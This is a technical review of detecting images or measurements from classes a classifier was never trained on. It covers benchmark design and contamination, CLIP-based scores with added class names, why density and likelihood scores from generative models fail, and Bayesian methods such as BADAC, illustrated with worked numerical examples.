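*OpenOOD* (2022), a standard collection of benchmarks, calls a test set "near" when only its classes differ from the known ones, and "far" when the images also differ obviously in style or setting. For ImageNet, NINCO counts as near, while the iNaturalist plants and OpenImage-O count as far. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the successor to *OpenOOD*, covers 40 methods and reports that most test sets in earlier work were far, so older results provide little evidence of how well classifiers detect new classes that look like known ones.

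A near class is harder to detect because it may differ from a known class in only a few features, while the others add noise. Suppose a network has 100 features, each varying independently within a known class with a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of known items from their class average then averages 100, and 95% of known items fall below about 124. If a new class differs by 5 standard deviations in a single feature, its squared distance averages 100 + 5² = 125, so a detector with a cutoff of 124 accepts about half of its items as known. A detector that used only that feature would catch nearly all of them, but there is no way to tell from the known data which feature that is. If the new class differed by 5 standard deviations in four features, its squared distance would average 200, and the first detector would accept almost none of its items.

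Far sets are also easier because detectors respond to style. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared new classes with unusual renderings of known ones, at a similar visual distance from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Energy and two newer scores flagged the renderings more reliably than the new classes. In one example, three detectors ranked an image of a known class as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. After a modest change in the image's appearance, that share fell to 84%, 62% and 61%, although the object and the network's answer stayed the same. Some of the detectors' success on far sets therefore comes from responding to style, which would cause false alarms in use.

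### Adding the names of possible new classes

Some image classifiers learn from captions instead of class labels. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. Training pushes the vectors of an image and its caption towards the same direction. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a weasel" and picks the closest. The user supplies only a list of class names and can add to it without retraining the model.

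This makes it possible to put candidates for the new class on the list. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced a score called NegLabel that does so. Write cos(x, t) for the cosine similarity between image x and name t, which is 1 when their vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is

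s(x) = K(x) / [K(x) + N(x)]

K(x) = sum of exp(cos(x, t) / τ) over the known names

N(x) = sum of exp(cos(x, t) / τ) over the added names

and the detector flags images with a low s(x). The constant τ is 0.01, which magnifies small differences. This is necessary because, as Jiang and colleagues note, CLIP's similarities are typically only about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair.

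Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.28 to "weasel" and about 0.10 to every other known name. Adding 10,000 unrelated names, each also at 0.10, barely lowers s(x). K is about e²⁸ and N is 10,000 × e¹⁰, so s(x) is 0.9998 and the tayra is still classified as known. Adding "tayra", with a similarity of 0.31, lowers the score to 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.05. Adding a related name instead, such as "marten" at 0.29, lowers it to 0.27, so a list can help without containing the correct name. But close names also lower the scores of known images. If a real weasel has similarities of 0.31 to "weasel" and 0.29 to "tayra", adding "tayra" lowers its score from almost 1 to 0.88.

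Jiang and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing names unlike the known ones. They took the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large database of English words, and kept the 10,000 furthest in meaning from the known classes. With CLIP, this method missed 25.4% of new-class images at a 5% false-alarm rate on the ImageNet test sets in common use at the time, which were mostly far ones. However, the selection rule tends to leave out a name like "tayra" because it is close in meaning to "weasel".

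Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several lists of added names on Fi-ImageNet-1k, using eight models that match images to text. Besides WordNet names, they tried EOE, a method that uses 500 outlier categories suggested by a language model and also adds a penalty to the score. They also asked GPT-5.4 for 20 lookalikes of each known class, about 19,600 names in all. Finally, they used the true names of the 522 new classes. The last column gives the results for SigLIP2-g, which had the lowest miss rates.

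| Added names | Average miss rate, eight models | Miss rate, SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet names | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 500 suggested outlier categories (EOE) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| 20 suggested lookalikes per known class | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| WordNet names and lookalikes | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The 522 true names | 13.8% | 6.0% |

Naming candidates helps. The lookalike list beat both the WordNet names and the EOE categories on all eight models. It misses 51% of the new images, compared with 64.4% for the best ordinary classifier and 6% when the true names are supplied. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are good enough to separate these classes, and that the obstacle is that the right names aren't known in advance.

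That conclusion seems right, though the 6% probably overstates what a better list could achieve. The list of true names is short and contains only correct names. A realistic list would include the same names among thousands of others, some of which would match images of known classes and force a more lenient threshold. When Rozumnyi and colleagues lengthened the list by pooling ten runs of GPT-5.4, which gave about 74 lookalikes per class, the average miss rate rose to 60.9%. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) note in *COOkeD* that assuming knowledge of all the new classes can count as an unfair advantage, since a detector with the full list is just a classifier with more classes.

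The best list also depends on how similar the new classes are to the training classes, which someone choosing a list has to guess. On the iNaturalist plants, the average miss rate was 1.2% with the WordNet names and 40.4% with the lookalikes. On NINCO, it was 44.9% with the WordNet names, 50.4% with the lookalikes, and 40.7% with both lists combined.

### Is the class still new after training on the web?

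Models trained on web captions make it harder to define a new class, because a caption is a kind of label. A model that can pick out tayras when given the word "tayra" has almost certainly learned something about them from captions. The detector then has to recognise that the class is missing from the user's list, even though it is not new to the model.

Among the ordinary classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, those trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had lowest miss rates averaging 79.0%, compared with 73.7% for those that had first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. On average, then, both groups accepted most images of new classes as known. In seven pairs of otherwise matched models, training on the larger collection first always lowered the miss rate, by 4.7 points on average. The same doubt applies here, because some of the 522 new classes may well have labels in ImageNet-21K,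 which would account for part of the gain.

Whether the model has seen an unlisted object before doesn't matter to a user who only wants to keep such objects away from a classifier. It matters when people use test results to predict how the model will handle something nobody has photographed and captioned, such as an undescribed species or a new kind of machine fault. No list of candidate names can include such a class, although the name of a similar-looking class might still help the model detect it.

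Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that researchers have mostly tested CLIP in its "comfort zone", natural photographs of objects like those common on the web. On a set of texture images, CLIP detected near classes very poorly, and a small network trained on the textures did much better. They recommend averaging the class probabilities of three classifiers: CLIP with a list of names, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features, and an ordinary network trained on the known classes.

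### How benchmarks mislead

Many test sets of "new" classes include images of known ones. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. In Places and Species, more than half of the images they checked showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes.

| Test set | Images that contain a known class |
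|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a supposedly new class is a known one under another name. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". In other cases, the picture contains a known object, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

These errors penalise good detectors. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a strong network recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and accepted the image with high confidence, which counted as a miss. A weaker network did not recognise the pole, and its low confidence counted as a detection. On Species, 57% of the images contain known objects, so a perfect detector would accept them and have a measured miss rate of 57%. EVA02-L's lowest miss rate there was 40%, which suggests that it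 failed to recognise many of the known objects. When Rozumnyi and colleagues switched to cleaned samples of 11 popular test sets, EVA02-L's average miss rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

The two groups of new ImageNet classes that Vaze and colleagues used are also contaminated, at 42% for the similar classes and 53% for the dissimilar ones. Contamination penalizes accurate networks, so it probably weakened the link they found between accuracy and detection rather than creating it.

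Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid this problem. They chose 64 classes, inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of a known object. ImageNet-OOD is a larger set with the same aim, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives its size as 637 classes. Both use images from outside ImageNet's 1,000-class collection, so their style may still differ in ways a detector can exploit.

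A benchmark can also have the opposite problem, where a class labelled as new was in the network's training data. This happened with the memos in Balachandran's document test, which led him to develop a check for other benchmarks. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the known and supposedly new classes should separate a leaked class almost perfectly, because the network learned to recognise it. Detectors fitted only to the known data should do badly, because that data includes the leaked class. The check flags a leak when the labelled classifier's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the best detector's is below 0.65. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

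Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard pairs of known and new image sets. It raised an alarm for only one, a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. He considers this pair hard but free of leaks, and attributes the alarm to CIFAR-10's broad classes overlapping with CIFAR-100's narrower ones. Such leaks therefore seem rare in the usual image benchmarks, which take the new classes from a separate dataset. They are a greater risk when someone builds a near test set by holding out one class of a single dataset.

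The best detector on a clean benchmark may not be the best elsewhere. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors for image-text models on 17 datasets, treating each dataset's classes in turn as the known ones. The best detector varied by dataset, and every detector missed more than 80% of the images from new classes on at least one dataset. In a comparison of three image-text models, the best detector also depended on the model for 7 of 13 datasets.

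They trace the reversals to whether a score uses the gaps between the similarities, as softmax confidence does, or their overall level, as the maximum logit does. With ImageNet as the known data, the gaps were more informative, and softmax confidence missed 60% of the new images while the maximum logit missed 73%. With a dataset of 200 bird species, softmax confidence missed 23% and the maximum logit missed 2%.

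NegLabel was no more dependable. Using its WordNet names instead of softmax confidence cut the miss rate by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. The words it selected for each dataset overlapped by about 90%, and words that cover the concepts around ImageNet's classes well are little help in telling digits from other small images.

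De la Jara and colleagues address this by converting the original score, a measure of level and a measure of the gaps into percentiles among known images. They judge each image by the lowest of the three, so it passes only if it looks ordinary on all of them. Averaged over five benchmarks, this cut the miss rate of softmax confidence from 42.6% to 30.5%. They developed the method on smaller versions of the same benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. But the method also improved 61 of 65 combinations of detector and dataset in a broader test, and it made the choice of original detector matter much less.

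### Detectors outside image classification

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested whether detectors developed for images also work in materials science. Their networks take the structure of a crystal and predict a physical property, such as its stiffness or refractive index. They held out one group of materials at a time, for example all carbides or all crystals with cubic symmetry, and asked 15 detectors to flag it from the network's features. Across 264 combinations of property, network and held-out group, the best detector had an average AUROC of only 0.531. Choosing the held-out materials in other ways did not help much, and on two of the five properties, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors still stayed within about 0.05 of chance.

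Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers with labels for both groups, to test whether the features contained enough information to tell them apart. For three of the five properties, even these classifiers did no better than chance, so no detector using the same features could be expected to succeed. For refractive index and shear modulus (a measure of stiffness), they averaged about 0.60, against 0.52 for the detectors, and in some cases they separated the groups almost perfectly. Better detectors could help for these two properties, but the other three would need networks that learn different features.

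These networks predict numbers, so their training doesn't encourage them to separate kinds of material, and the results may be weak evidence about classifiers. The held-out materials also weren't always harder for the networks, whose predictions were at least as accurate for them as for the familiar materials in 111 of the 264 combinations.

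## Does low probability under a model of the data mark a new class?

A detector can work without a classifier by fitting a model of how the known data are distributed, written p(x), and flagging items to which the model gives a low density. Smyth and Mellstrom's density model for antenna faults worked roughly this way. The approach seems to avoid Li and colleagues' main complaint about classifiers, because p(x) describes the input itself rather than which known label fits it best.

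A low density only means that an item is rare among known items. The chance that it belongs to a new class also depends on how often that class produces items like it.

### Rare items and new items

If a share π of the items is new, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an item x is new:

P(new | x) / P(known | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × r(x), with r(x) = p(x | new) / p(x | known)

A density model of the known classes gives only the denominator of r(x), the density of new items at x divided by the density of known items there. If known items follow N(0,1) and new items follow N(2,1), then r(x) = exp(2x − 2).

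| Item | Density among known items | Ratio r(x) | Probability of new, if half of all items are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −3 | 0.004 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| x = 0 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 12% |
| x = 1.5 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 73% |
| x = 3 | 0.004 | 55 | 98% |

The items at −3 and 3 have the same density, so a density score can't separate them, although one is almost certainly known and the other almost certainly new. The item at 1.5 is fairly ordinary for a known item but still favours the new class. (If only a tenth of all items were new, its probability of being new would be 23%.)

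At a false alarm rate of 5%, a density threshold flags everything beyond 1.96 in either direction and catches 52% of new items. A threshold on the ratio flags everything above 1.64 and catches 64%. The AUROC is 0.86 for density and 0.92 for the ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other score has a higher detection rate than the ratio at any false alarm rate.

Li and colleagues use the same two distributions to show that a model with a poorer fit to the known data can be better at detecting a new class. Suppose the model is N(μ,1). The best fit is μ = 0, but moving μ far to the left improves detection, because the density then falls steadily as x rises and ranks items exactly as the ratio does.

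If the new class is spread evenly over the region of interest, the numerator of r(x) is constant, so ranking items by low density is the same as ranking them by r(x). Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that density gives the best possible AUROC under this assumption. They consider an even spread a possible default when nothing is known about the new class.

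### Density depends on the scale of measurement

"Spread evenly" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. If y = g(x) is the same measurement on another scale, its density is

p(y) = p(x) / |g′(x)|

because stretching a region of the scale thins out the items in it. Suppose x is the logarithm of a weight y, so that y = exp(x), and known items again follow N(0,1) in x. On the log scale, an item at x = −2 has about a seventh of the density of an item at x = 0. On the weight scale, the two densities are exactly equal, and the densest point is at x = −1. The ratio r(x) is the same on both scales, because the factor |g′(x)| appears in its numerator and denominator and cancels.

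A more extreme change of scale, replacing each x with its percentile among known items, makes density useless because every known item then has the same density, however accurate the model is. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) generalised this argument. As Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) summarise it in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, even a perfect model can fail because of how the data are represented.

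Järve and colleagues accept that density depends on the representation, and suggest that there may always be a transformation that makes the new data uniform. In one dimension, replacing each x with its percentile among new items does this. But computing those percentiles requires knowing the distribution of the new class, so choosing a scale for a density detector means assuming something about what new items look like.

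How finely a model divides the known data also matters. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of every breed could give a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat, although both are known. A model that records only "dog" and "cat" would be better for detecting other animals.

### High likelihoods for foreign images

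Deep generative models are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data well enough to produce new examples. Many can also compute or approximate p(x), so they seemed a natural choice for detecting unfamiliar images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found the opposite of what they expected.

Their main model, Glow, is a normalizing flow. A flow converts an image x reversibly into a list of numbers z = f(x) that should follow a standard bell curve, and computes

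log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. After training on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, Glow averaged 3.46 on unseen CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on photographs of house numbers. With 3,072 values per image, the house numbers came out ahead by about 3,300 bits each. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing.

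Two other types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher probability to house numbers, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. The stretching term accounted for the gap in probability in the standard model, but the gap remained in a version where that term was the same for every image. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images.

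Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, because their pixel values have a similar average but vary less. Fading images towards grey raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour scored highest. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) adds that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the pictures show, and that these relations are much the same in all sorts of pictures.

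Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, express the effect of simplicity as a formula. For data from a distribution Q scored by a model P,

average log p(x) = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy, which is lower for simpler data, and KL(Q‖P) measures how badly P describes Q. New data get a higher average log density than known data when their lower entropy outweighs their worse fit. Suppose a known image consists of 3,072 independent numbers from N(0,1), while the numbers in a new image have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8. For each number, the lower entropy raises the average log density by 0.22 and the worse fit lowers it by 0.04. The net gain of 0.18 per number comes to about 553 for the whole image, whereas the log densities of known images have a standard deviation of about 39. Practically every new image therefore has a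 higher density than every known one, even though the model of the known images is perfect.

In this example, the density is highest at the centre, where all 3,072 numbers are zero, but the model almost never produces anything near that point. Known images lie about √3072, or 55, from the centre, and rarely outside the range 53 to 58. The thin shell at that distance has so much more volume than the region near the centre that it contains nearly all known images, although its density is lower. This shell is called the typical set. The new images lie about 44 from the centre, which is too close to be in the typical set.

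### Repairs and objections

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed flagging items whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a batch of M items, their test accepts the batch as known if

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H | ≤ ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data, and resampled known data determine ε. With M = 1 the test judges single items. It caught the foreign images in several of the cases that had defeated plain likelihood, but for the same pair of datasets the result could change drastically with the generative model. It also can't detect new data whose likelihoods happen to match those of known data.

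Other repairs bring in something like the missing numerator of r(x). Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a second model on perturbed versions of the known images, so that it learned mostly background, and compared the two likelihoods. Serrà and colleagues (2020) corrected the likelihood for how well a general-purpose compressor such as PNG shrinks the image. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared these methods using a generative model trained on pictures of clothing:

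| Foreign images | AUROC, plain likelihood | AUROC, ratio to background model | AUROC, corrected for compressibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16.5% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 63.0% | 96.7% | 62.9% |
| House numbers | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 49.0% |

Both repairs correct the failure on the digits, but each fails badly on some other data that plain likelihood detects almost perfectly. One would expect this if each repair amounts to a different guess about the new data.

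*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that some such failure is unavoidable. For practically any score computed from a single item, there are new distributions that produce the same distribution of scores as the known one. For example, suppose known items follow N(0,1) and new items follow only the positive half of that curve, at double the height. Both groups then have the same distribution of distances from zero, and so of densities under the known model. A density score therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, and the typicality test does no better on single items, even though new items are never negative.

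Zhang and colleagues also reject typicality as an explanation for the house numbers. That explanation requires house numbers to have high density but tiny total probability under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images. They find it more plausible that nobody would ever draw a house number from that distribution. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero and detect all of them, so the failure must come from errors in the fitted model. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had already argued that we should expect such results from a misspecified model. It added that likelihood on held-out images can't rule out misspecification, because nobody knows the entropy of real images and therefore what likelihood a perfect model would achieve.

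Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) disagree in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They developed a new test from the idea of typical sets, and concluded from its success that a likelihood test can fail even when the model is well calibrated. For house numbers, Zhang and colleagues' account seems more convincing. But it justifies using density as a score only when known and new items never overlap. When their distributions overlap, as N(0,1) and N(2,1) do, density is an inferior score even with a perfect model.

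Li and colleagues object that typicality is also arbitrary. Consider a point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1. Its distance from the centre is √3072, which is typical, but the average of its coordinates is 1, about 55 standard deviations from the expected value of 0. The centre has the expected average, but its distance of 0 is highly unusual.

### Better models do not always detect better

Li and colleagues found the conflict between fit and detection in trained networks too. They fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score to the features of an ImageNet network, then gradually replaced its measured covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how features vary. The fit to known images got steadily worse, while detection of the new classes in ImageNet-OOD got steadily better. This is probably because many of the directions that the Mahalanobis score weights most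 heavily have nothing to do with class.

Among flows of several sizes trained on photographs of faces, those with the worst fit were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, but beyond a certain point detection declined as the fit improved. A modern diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, detected iNaturalist plants reasonably well but failed completely on textures. It could often restore noisy texture images accurately without having trained on them, so its reconstruction error was of little use for detecting them.

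Järve and colleagues got a more favourable result by fitting a diffusion model to a classifier's features instead of to pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, its density had an AUROC of 87% on similar foreign images, while three simpler density models scored between 60% and 69%, so better density estimation sometimes helps. A variant that used only the likelihood of the final noise scored 89%, close to the 91% of the best competing detector, nearest-neighbour distance. But on a 200-class version of ImageNet, the diffusion density scored only 52% on similar foreign images, while a single Gaussian scored 71% and the best competing detector 84%. They suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes.

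### Where density works well

The strongest recent case for density comes from tabular data. Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow against 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. Flagging inputs with low likelihood under the flow had the highest average AUROC, 86%, against 84% for the runner-up, and also beat the typicality test. The flow fell below chance on only one dataset, where eight of the other 13 detectors did too. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its average score on these same datasets, which somewhat inflates all the scores. The benchmark covers anomalies in general, so it is indirect evidence about new classes.

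Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images to tables having fewer dimensions and columns that are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. When the researchers reduced CIFAR-100 images from 1,024 independent components to 30, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 8% to 35%. This supports the explanation based on dimension, but 35% is still worse than guessing.

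Density also worked better on features from pre-trained networks, where the flow beat six other deep detectors on nine of ten image and text datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 95% on CIFAR-10 to 50% on film reviews, so the choice of features still mattered a lot.

Other recent methods compute many statistics instead of a single likelihood. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) add several levels of noise to an image, remove it with a diffusion model, and compare the images before and after in pixels, structure and texture. With ImageNet as the known data, this method had an average AUROC of 74%, compared with 65% for the best of ten classifier-based scores, but on CIFAR-10 it was slightly below the best. A small network trained on these statistics, with labelled examples of several kinds of unfamiliar data, could also identify the kind 62% of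 the time, compared with 34% using all ten classifier-based scores together. This could help separate new classes from background shift, but only for kinds of shift included in the labelled examples.

### Rejecting items by ratio

A density detector already makes an assumption about new data, so it may be better to state that assumption. A Bayesian classifier can include an explicit likelihood for the new class, or a detector can estimate the ratio directly from an unlabelled batch. Another option is to predict p_use(x), the distribution of all the items the classifier will receive in use, and compare it with the training distribution, p_train(x).

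One conservative rule answers an item with probability

a(x) = min[1, d × p_train(x) / p_use(x)]

and otherwise passes it to a person. It therefore rejects items that are much more probable in use than in training. Suppose the classifier's errors have an average cost of at most 1 on the training distribution, and nothing is known about which inputs cause them. Because p_use(x) × a(x) never exceeds d × p_train(x), the expected cost of errors in use is at most d, even if they all fall on the worst possible inputs. A smaller d gives a stronger guarantee but sends more items to a person.

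In the earlier example, suppose we predict that half the items in use will be new, and set d = 2. At x = −3, an item is half as probable in use as in training, so the classifier always answers, whereas a density threshold would have flagged the item. The classifier also always answers at x = 1.5, where an item is 1.9 times as probable in use as in training. At x = 3, an item is 28 times as probable in use, so the classifier answers only 7% of the time.

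The guarantee depends on how accurate the prediction is. If p_use leaves out the new class and equals p_train, the rule with d = 2 answers everything, including an item at x = 10. The rule can also reject far too much. If each input carries a timestamp, every input in use is later than every input in training, so the rule would reject nearly all of them.

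## How can a Bayesian classifier give a probability to "none of the known classes"?

The classifier needs one more class on its list, with a prior and a likelihood of its own. Let π_new be the expected share of new items, and p(x | new) their expected density at x. Bayes' rule then gives

P(new | x) = π_new p(x | new) / [π₁ p(x | 1) + … + π_K p(x | K) + π_new p(x | new)]

The denominator, which now includes the new class, is the evidence for the item, meaning its density averaged over all the options.

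Adding a class for new items fixes the earlier example, in which class A follows N(0,1) and class B follows N(4,1). Suppose 1% of items are new and spread evenly between −20 and 20, so their density is 0.025, and the other 99% are split equally between A and B. The two-class version assigned the item at x = 10 to B with near certainty. That item now has a 99.999% probability of being new, because the new class contributes 0.00025 to the denominator, far more than A and B together. The item at x = 2, which is ambiguous between A and B, has only a 0.5% probability of being new.

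Smyth's antenna monitor had an extra class for "none of the known classes". Calculating this class's probability is easy, but someone first has to choose a prior and a likelihood for a class that nobody has seen.

### How BADAC scores the known classes

In *Bayesian Anomaly Detection and Classification* (2019), Roberts, Bassett and Lochner designed BADAC for scientific measurements with known errors. One of their examples is the study of dark energy, which requires supernovae of a particular type. Forcing each supernova into a single class lets other types contaminate the sample and bias the results. Using class probabilities throughout the analysis avoids this.

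In the simplest case, a class has one training reading y, whose error has standard deviation σ_y, and there is one test reading d with error σ_d. BADAC assumes that if d belongs to the class, both readings are noisy measurements of the same true value t. Nobody knows t, so the method averages over it, treating all values as equally plausible beforehand:

p(d | class) = ∫ N(d; t, σ_d²) N(y; t, σ_y²) dt

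where N(d; t, σ_d²) is the height at d of a bell curve with mean t and variance σ_d². There is a shortcut to the answer. Each reading equals t plus an error, so t cancels in d − y, which is just the difference between two independent errors. That difference has mean zero, and its variance is the sum of the two variances:

p(d | class) = N(d − y; 0, σ_d² + σ_y²)

The paper prints a longer version of the formula that omits a square in the exponent. As printed, it gives a density of practically zero for two identical readings of 10, each with an error of 0.3, when the density should be at its maximum.

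With n training examples, there are n unknown true values. BADAC assumes that the test item shares its true value with one of the examples, each equally likely. This is a modelling choice, which Roberts and colleagues describe as a kernel density estimate, and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. It simplifies the calculation a great deal, because each term of the average involves only one true value, and the n-dimensional integral splits into n copies of the one above. If each item also has m features with independent errors, the densities of the features multiply:

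p(d | class) = (1/n) Σ_i Π_j N(d_j − y_ij; 0, σ_dj² + σ_ij²)

where i runs over the training examples and j over the features. The product is inside the sum, so a test curve has to match some single training curve along its whole length. Matching one curve at the start and another at the end isn't enough.

BADAC needs enough training examples to cover each class. Suppose the true values in a class range from 0 to 3, but the only training readings are 0 and 3, and every reading has an error of 0.1. A test reading of 1.5 is more than ten combined standard deviations from both, so BADAC gives it a density of practically zero even though it lies in the middle of the class. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes little variation within a class beyond measurement error, and suggest fitting an extra spread for each class where this is false.

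### A flat likelihood for the new class

For the new class, Roberts and colleagues use a flat likelihood, equal to 1/(b − a) for readings between a and b and zero elsewhere. Suppose there is one known class with a single training value of 0, both errors are 0.3, the flat range runs from −4 to 4, and the prior for a new class is 1%. The combined variance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the combined standard deviation is 0.42. A test value of 1.5 has a density of 0.0018 under the known class and 1/8 = 0.125 under the new one. Weighting each by its prior gives

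P(new | d = 1.5) = 0.01 × 0.125 / (0.99 × 0.0018 + 0.01 × 0.125) ≈ 41%

The same calculation for other test values and wider ranges gives the following:

| Test value | Range −4 to 4 | Range −40 to 40 | Range −400 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| d = 1.5 | 41% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| d = 2 | 99% | 90% | 47% |

Choosing a wider range to allow for more kinds of new items makes the classifier less likely to call anything new. The likelihood must total one over the whole range, so widening the range lowers it everywhere. With one feature, the effect is modest. The test value at which "new" reaches 50% rises from 1.54 to 1.79 when the range is ten times wider, and to 2.01 when it is a hundred times wider.

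With many features the effect can be severe, because a flat density over m features is (1/8)^m for the narrowest range and (1/80)^m for the next. For example, a classifier might compare a curve of 100 points with one training curve that has the same errors. If the new curve belongs to the known class, the squared difference at each point, divided by the combined variance, averages 1, and the average over the curve rarely falls outside 0.7 to 1.3. The classifier calls the curve new only if this average exceeds 4.1 with the narrow range, or 8.7 with the range ten times wider. It would therefore accept a curve with an average of 3 as known, even though that average is about 14 standard deviations above the value expected for the known class.

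A range that is too narrow causes a different error. With the range from −4 to 4, a reading of 5 has zero likelihood under the new class and a tiny but positive likelihood under the known one, so the classifier assigns it to the known class with certainty. Roberts and colleagues guard against this by making the range twice as wide as the observed data. They also suggest a broad bell curve, which never reaches zero. They warn that if the assumption about the anomaly is completely wrong, the method may miss it.

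### Ranking items without describing the new class

Roberts and colleagues also offer a way to avoid choosing a likelihood for the new class. It adds up the prior-weighted likelihoods of the known classes,

T(d) = π₁ p(d | 1) + … + π_K p(d | K)

and ranks test items from the smallest total to the largest. A user who expects about 1% of the items to be new can then examine the lowest 1%.

Within the flat range, the probability of "new" is c / [T(d) + c], where c is the same for every item, so it rises whenever T(d) falls. Ranking items by this probability therefore gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest T(d), and the flat likelihood only determines where the cut-off lies. This means BADAC ranks items by density, and its ranking has the same weaknesses as other density scores when a new class overlaps with the known ones.

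Noisy readings can also rank as novel when some readings are less accurate than others. In the example with a training value of 0, a test reading of 0 with an error of 30 gets a density of 0.013. An accurate reading of 1.2 gets 0.017, although it is almost three combined standard deviations from the training value. The useless reading therefore ranks as more novel. A better method would model the distribution of true values for new items, then widen it by the same measurement error. This would also lower a noisy reading's density under the new class, so its probability of being new would stay close to the prior.

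### Turning a new item into a known class

When the new class explains an item better than any known class does, BADAC can add the item to the training data as a class with a single example. Suppose the item at d = 2 becomes class C in this way, and C and "new" each have a prior of 1%. A later reading of 2.3 then has an 85% probability of belonging to C, a 15% probability of belonging to yet another new class, and practically no chance of belonging to the original known class. The list of classes can keep growing this way, in what Roberts and colleagues call the online version of the method.

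This scheme can confirm a new class without anyone examining the item. A single faulty reading could therefore become a class, and later faults of the same kind would appear to confirm it. Having a person check the first example, or waiting for several similar items, would reduce this risk.

### BADAC on simulated curves

Roberts and colleagues tested BADAC on noisy simulated curves. The two known classes were sine waves of varying frequency and parabolas of varying shape, and each made up about half of the 15,000 training curves. In the test set, 1% of the curves belonged to neither class. These were steps, broad humps, and sums of five sine waves, usually of higher frequency. The noise was normally distributed, as BADAC's formula assumes, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for parabolas and 0.3 for everything else.

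In a second experiment, the new items were harder to spot. They were ordinary sine waves with one narrow spike or dip, typically 1.5 units in size, at a random position. The two comparison methods were local outlier factor, which flags items whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours, and isolation forest, which flags items that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest.

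| Result | BADAC | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, new kinds of curve | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| AUROC, narrow spikes | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of flags with truth, new kinds of curve | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Correlation of flags with truth, narrow spikes | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
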